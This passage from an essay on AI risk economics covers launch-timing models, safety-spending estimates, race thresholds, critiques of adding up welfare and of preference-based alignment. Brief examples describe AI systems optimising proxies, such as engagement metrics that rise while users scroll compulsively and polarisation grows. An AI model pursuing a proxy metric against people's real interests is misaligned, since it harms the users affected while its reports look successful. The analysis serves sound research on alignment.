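Bostrom's result also depends on a utility curve, in his case for years of life. Few people would toss a coin to decide between dying now and doubling the time they have left. The mild curve he takes from health economics allows for this reluctance but lowers the 97 percent limit only to about 93 percent. On a view he calls the "full cup", a person gains little from living much past 70. The limit would then be close to zero, unless superintelligence also made life much better. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people confuse old age with the illness and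 loneliness that now come with it.

Bostrom also counts only people who already exist, and leaves future generations for another paper. But he accepts that an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and that some people have preferences about future generations. If most people want humanity to continue, extinction would frustrate that wish as well as shorten their lives, and a count of life-years includes only the second harm. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, a critical reply to Bostrom and Amodei, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so a model based on his own life expectancy would favor an earlier launch for him than for most people. Bostrom warns that his models do not on their own imply particular policies, since a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

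### What to spend on reducing the risk

A society that has already decided to build advanced AI can use the same arithmetic to set a safety budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000. That is more than annual economic output per person, which is about $85,000.

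His main estimate assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over a decade. It also assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of its output on reducing the risk every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation leaves out the value of future generations. Including future people equal in number to the current population would raise the recommended spending to 29.5 percent.

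Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The weakest part of the estimate is how well spending works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

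Societies also don't seem to spend as these models recommend. Jones cites an earlier calculation that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's output to avoid Covid-19, based on an early estimate that it would kill 0.44 percent of them. The country lost nearly 4 percent of its output by limiting economic activity. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because those limits prevented only some of the deaths, but few people believe anyone chose the 4 percent by weighing costs and benefits.

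### What totals do to the race

In the simple race model, if its rival pauses, a developer gains by building when the probability of losing control is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from losing control. Measuring *W* and *D* in total welfare requires deciding whose welfare to count.

Suppose a leader thinks winning would do as much good as saving 800 million lives, and that losing control would kill 8 billion people. The threshold is 0.8/8.8, or about 9 percent. Suppose the leader also counts 8 trillion people who might live in the future, and believes that a pause would only postpone their lives. Losing control would destroy that future, so *D* becomes a thousand times as large and the threshold falls to 0.01 percent. Another leader might believe that humanity will waste its future unless the right side wins. That leader adds the 8 trillion lives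 to *W* instead, and the threshold rises to 99.9 percent. The two leaders agree about how many people might live but disagree about what would happen after a pause, which is even harder to know than the risk of losing control.

Jones found a similar reversal when he gave the future more weight. With infinite consumption and a utility curve that levels off, this lowered the highest acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent, because extinction would destroy more of what society values. But if AI also halved the death rate, the extra weight raised the limit from 30 to 91 percent, because many future generations would enjoy longer lives.

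Two governments that counted everyone equally and agreed about the facts would have no reason to race, because neither would mind which of them won. They would only have to decide together whether the benefits justified the risk. Actors with narrower concerns can find the risk more worthwhile than it is for humanity. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

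The people who make these decisions don't calculate this way. In 2026, company leaders talked about their rivals, their lead over China and the accidents their systems had caused. Governments put a value on lives when they write safety rules, but mostly on the lives of their own living citizens. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* argues that a democratic government shouldn't base policy on the value of all future lives, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now to reduce the risk of extinction. It also argues that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Payoffs based on total welfare are a poor guide to what leaders will do, though total welfare may still be a good standard for judging their decisions.

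### Objections to adding up welfare

Adding up welfare requires a common unit, but nobody can measure whether a year of one person's life contains more welfare than a year of another's. Jones assumes that everyone has the same utility curve. Using money as the unit instead would count a year of a poorer person's life for much less. On the curve 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to the average, someone who consumes half the average gets a utility of 5 from a year of life, compared with 6 for the average person. But each dollar matters more to the poorer person, who would give up less money for the year. In dollars, the poorer person's year is worth only about a fifth as much as the average person's.

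Defenders of utilitarian accounting reply that public decisions can't avoid comparisons between people. A hospital compares patients when it decides whom to treat first, and an agency that uses the same value of life for every citizen has chosen to count them equally. That choice is reasonable, but it is a moral judgement rather than an empirical finding.

Totals can also hide who gains. Suppose average consumption rises tenfold because a tenth of the population becomes 91 times as rich and everyone else stays the same. On the curve that levels off, the highest acceptable risk drops from 13 percent to less than 2 percent, because the people who receive the extra money get little benefit from most of it. A utilitarian sum can therefore take some account of inequality. But a utilitarian would still go ahead at a 1 percent risk, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk of death and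 gain nothing.

One remedy is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this would make the best launch date earlier, since old, sick or poor people have the most to gain and the least time to wait. That holds only if they receive the benefits, which his models assume.

People would also consent to different risks. If everyone's consumption rose tenfold, someone who now consumes half the average should accept a risk of up to 26 percent on the curve that levels off, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 6 percent. A single launch would decide for both. Defenders of an early launch can answer that a delay also affects people who didn't agree to it, including those who die before a cure arrives. But most of us think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an old one, and the sum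 gives both the same weight.

A related objection is that people have rights that a larger total benefit can't override. On this view, a company that knew its product would kill a tenth of its country's citizens couldn't justify selling it by how much richer it would make the survivors. Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people would reject this equivalence and that rejecting it could lead to more cautious limits.

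Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, sees the same problem inside AI systems. She argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward acts like a utilitarian who judges every act by its results. The comparison goes too far, since the reward for a system that learns to win at chess doesn't measure anyone's welfare. But the objections she draws from philosophy apply to a system whose reward is meant to measure the general good. It might ignore special duties, such as a parent's duty to a child, or harm a few people to benefit many. She suggests constraints that forbid certain acts whatever their benefits.

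Constraints are harder to apply to risks. A right never to be exposed to any risk of death would rule out driving, so we need to say how much risk is too much. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting research group, gives 1 percent existential risk per company per month as an example of a limit. By Gan's formula, a constant monthly risk of that size adds up to about 11 percent in a year. Anyone who argues for a lower or higher limit has to explain what the change in risk would be worth.

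Some values may not fit on any single scale. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, objects that models based on consumption, total utility or survival leave out much of what makes life good, such as health, relationships and control over one's own life. She proposes critical thresholds below which gains elsewhere can't compensate. For example, no amount of extra output would make up for citizens losing all say in how they live. She gives no formula because she thinks society should settle the moral choices before anyone calculates.

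Thresholds work well when some policy satisfies all of them. But if a ban on advanced AI would leave poor countries below a threshold for health, and a launch would leave everyone below a threshold for control, a government would still have to choose between the two policies.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

AI developers face a similar problem when they decide what a system should aim for. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. In one example, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and removes race from the data because he wants it to be fair. The program infers race from names and addresses and makes biased decisions, so it fails at direct alignment. In another, Mark builds a system that succeeds in keeping people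 on a social network, but political polarisation increases sharply and Mark does nothing. The system is directly aligned with Mark but socially misaligned, because the polarisation is an externality.

A social welfare function, which combines everyone's welfare into one number, could in theory settle what Mark's system should do. Korinek and Balwit use this as an ideal benchmark and accept that nobody can reach it. In practice, they expect society to agree on a partial ranking, which puts some outcomes above others and leaves the rest undecided. People who disagree about how much privacy to give up for security might still agree that a system should not publish private medical records for fun. Social norms and laws can enforce what people agree on without a complete sum of everyone's welfare.

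Many alignment researchers use preferences to fill the gap. A common way to train a language model is to show people two answers, ask which they prefer, and reward the model for producing answers like the preferred ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, calls the broader approach "preferentist" and disputes four assumptions behind it:

- Human behaviour is roughly the maximisation of preferences.
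- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out why people hold them. Preferences also change over time and with circumstances, so it's unclear which ones an AI system should follow. Combining many people's preferences also takes too much computation to be practical, may reward people for misreporting what they want, and may produce a total that favours something unacceptable.

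They propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. For example, if pupils would rather have the answers than work them out, an AI tutor that maximised their preferences would do their homework, but a good tutor would not. Different systems would follow different norms, so nobody would have to combine all of humanity's preferences into a single goal.

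This works best for roles people already understand. We have a fairly clear idea of what a good tutor or assistant does, but not of what a good superintelligence would do. The people affected would also have to agree on the norms, and where they can't, someone has to decide whose objections count most. Agreeing on norms may still be easier than adding up welfare, because people can often agree on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

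*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how widely researchers rely on preferences. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Some also used language models in place of human judges, which makes it harder for people to contest the results. However, Smart and colleagues searched for papers that cited four influential ones, including the best-known early papers on training with human preferences. The sample was therefore likely to contain many papers that use preferences, which makes it less informative about alignment research as a whole.

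*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a measure of preference can stop reflecting the value behind it. A person joins a social network because they want meaningful connection. The recommendation system records how much they use it, the company reports daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue. If the person begins to scroll compulsively, all three numbers improve. Similarly, someone who puts their career before their relationships makes the same choices whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure from others.

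Economists have tried to repair the method by excluding choices shaped by addiction or incomplete information. Edelman and colleagues reply that preferences alone can't tell us which choices to exclude, so the repair needs a separate theory of value. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which record what people care about, why, and how their values support one another. A system could represent that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. It could also treat a dispute about free speech as an exchange of reasons, whereas a ranking of preferences would show only that two groups want different things.

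Proponents of modelling people's values admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also requires someone to decide what counts as a real value and what is only a habit or a fad. They say that their models would leave people free to choose their own values, but a company that could classify its users' wishes as superficial would have a lot of power over those users. Preference measures are crude, but they make it harder for a company to overrule what its users say they want.

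### Trade-offs that nobody states

The main defence of adding benefits and catastrophes into one total is that people who refuse to do it still make trade-offs. Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss of AI services separately, without converting one into the other. In one scenario, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then resumes development on its original schedule and uses its spare computing power for more safety research. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work as promised.

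Almost everyone would choose the slower plan in that scenario, so nobody needs an exchange rate between services and risk. The choice would be harder if reducing the risk from 8 to 7 percent meant giving up a further 13 percent of services. A regulator's decision would then show whether they value that reduction at more or less than 13 percent of services, even if they never state an exchange rate.

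This doesn't prove that a single total is the right basis for the decision. Someone who refuses an offer of $1,000 to break a promise has made a trade-off, but they may have acted from what Sen called commitment, without putting a price on promises. Critics can also fairly object if an analyst presents one number and hides the curve that produced it. Jones avoids this by showing how much his answers change with the curve.

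A rough calculation can still show that nobody has thought a decision through. Suppose a $50 billion programme would reduce the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. In a country of 340 million people, it would save 34,000 lives on average, at about $1.5 million each. American agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more. A government that rejected the programme might have good reason to doubt that it would work, in which case it could publish its own estimate for researchers to check.
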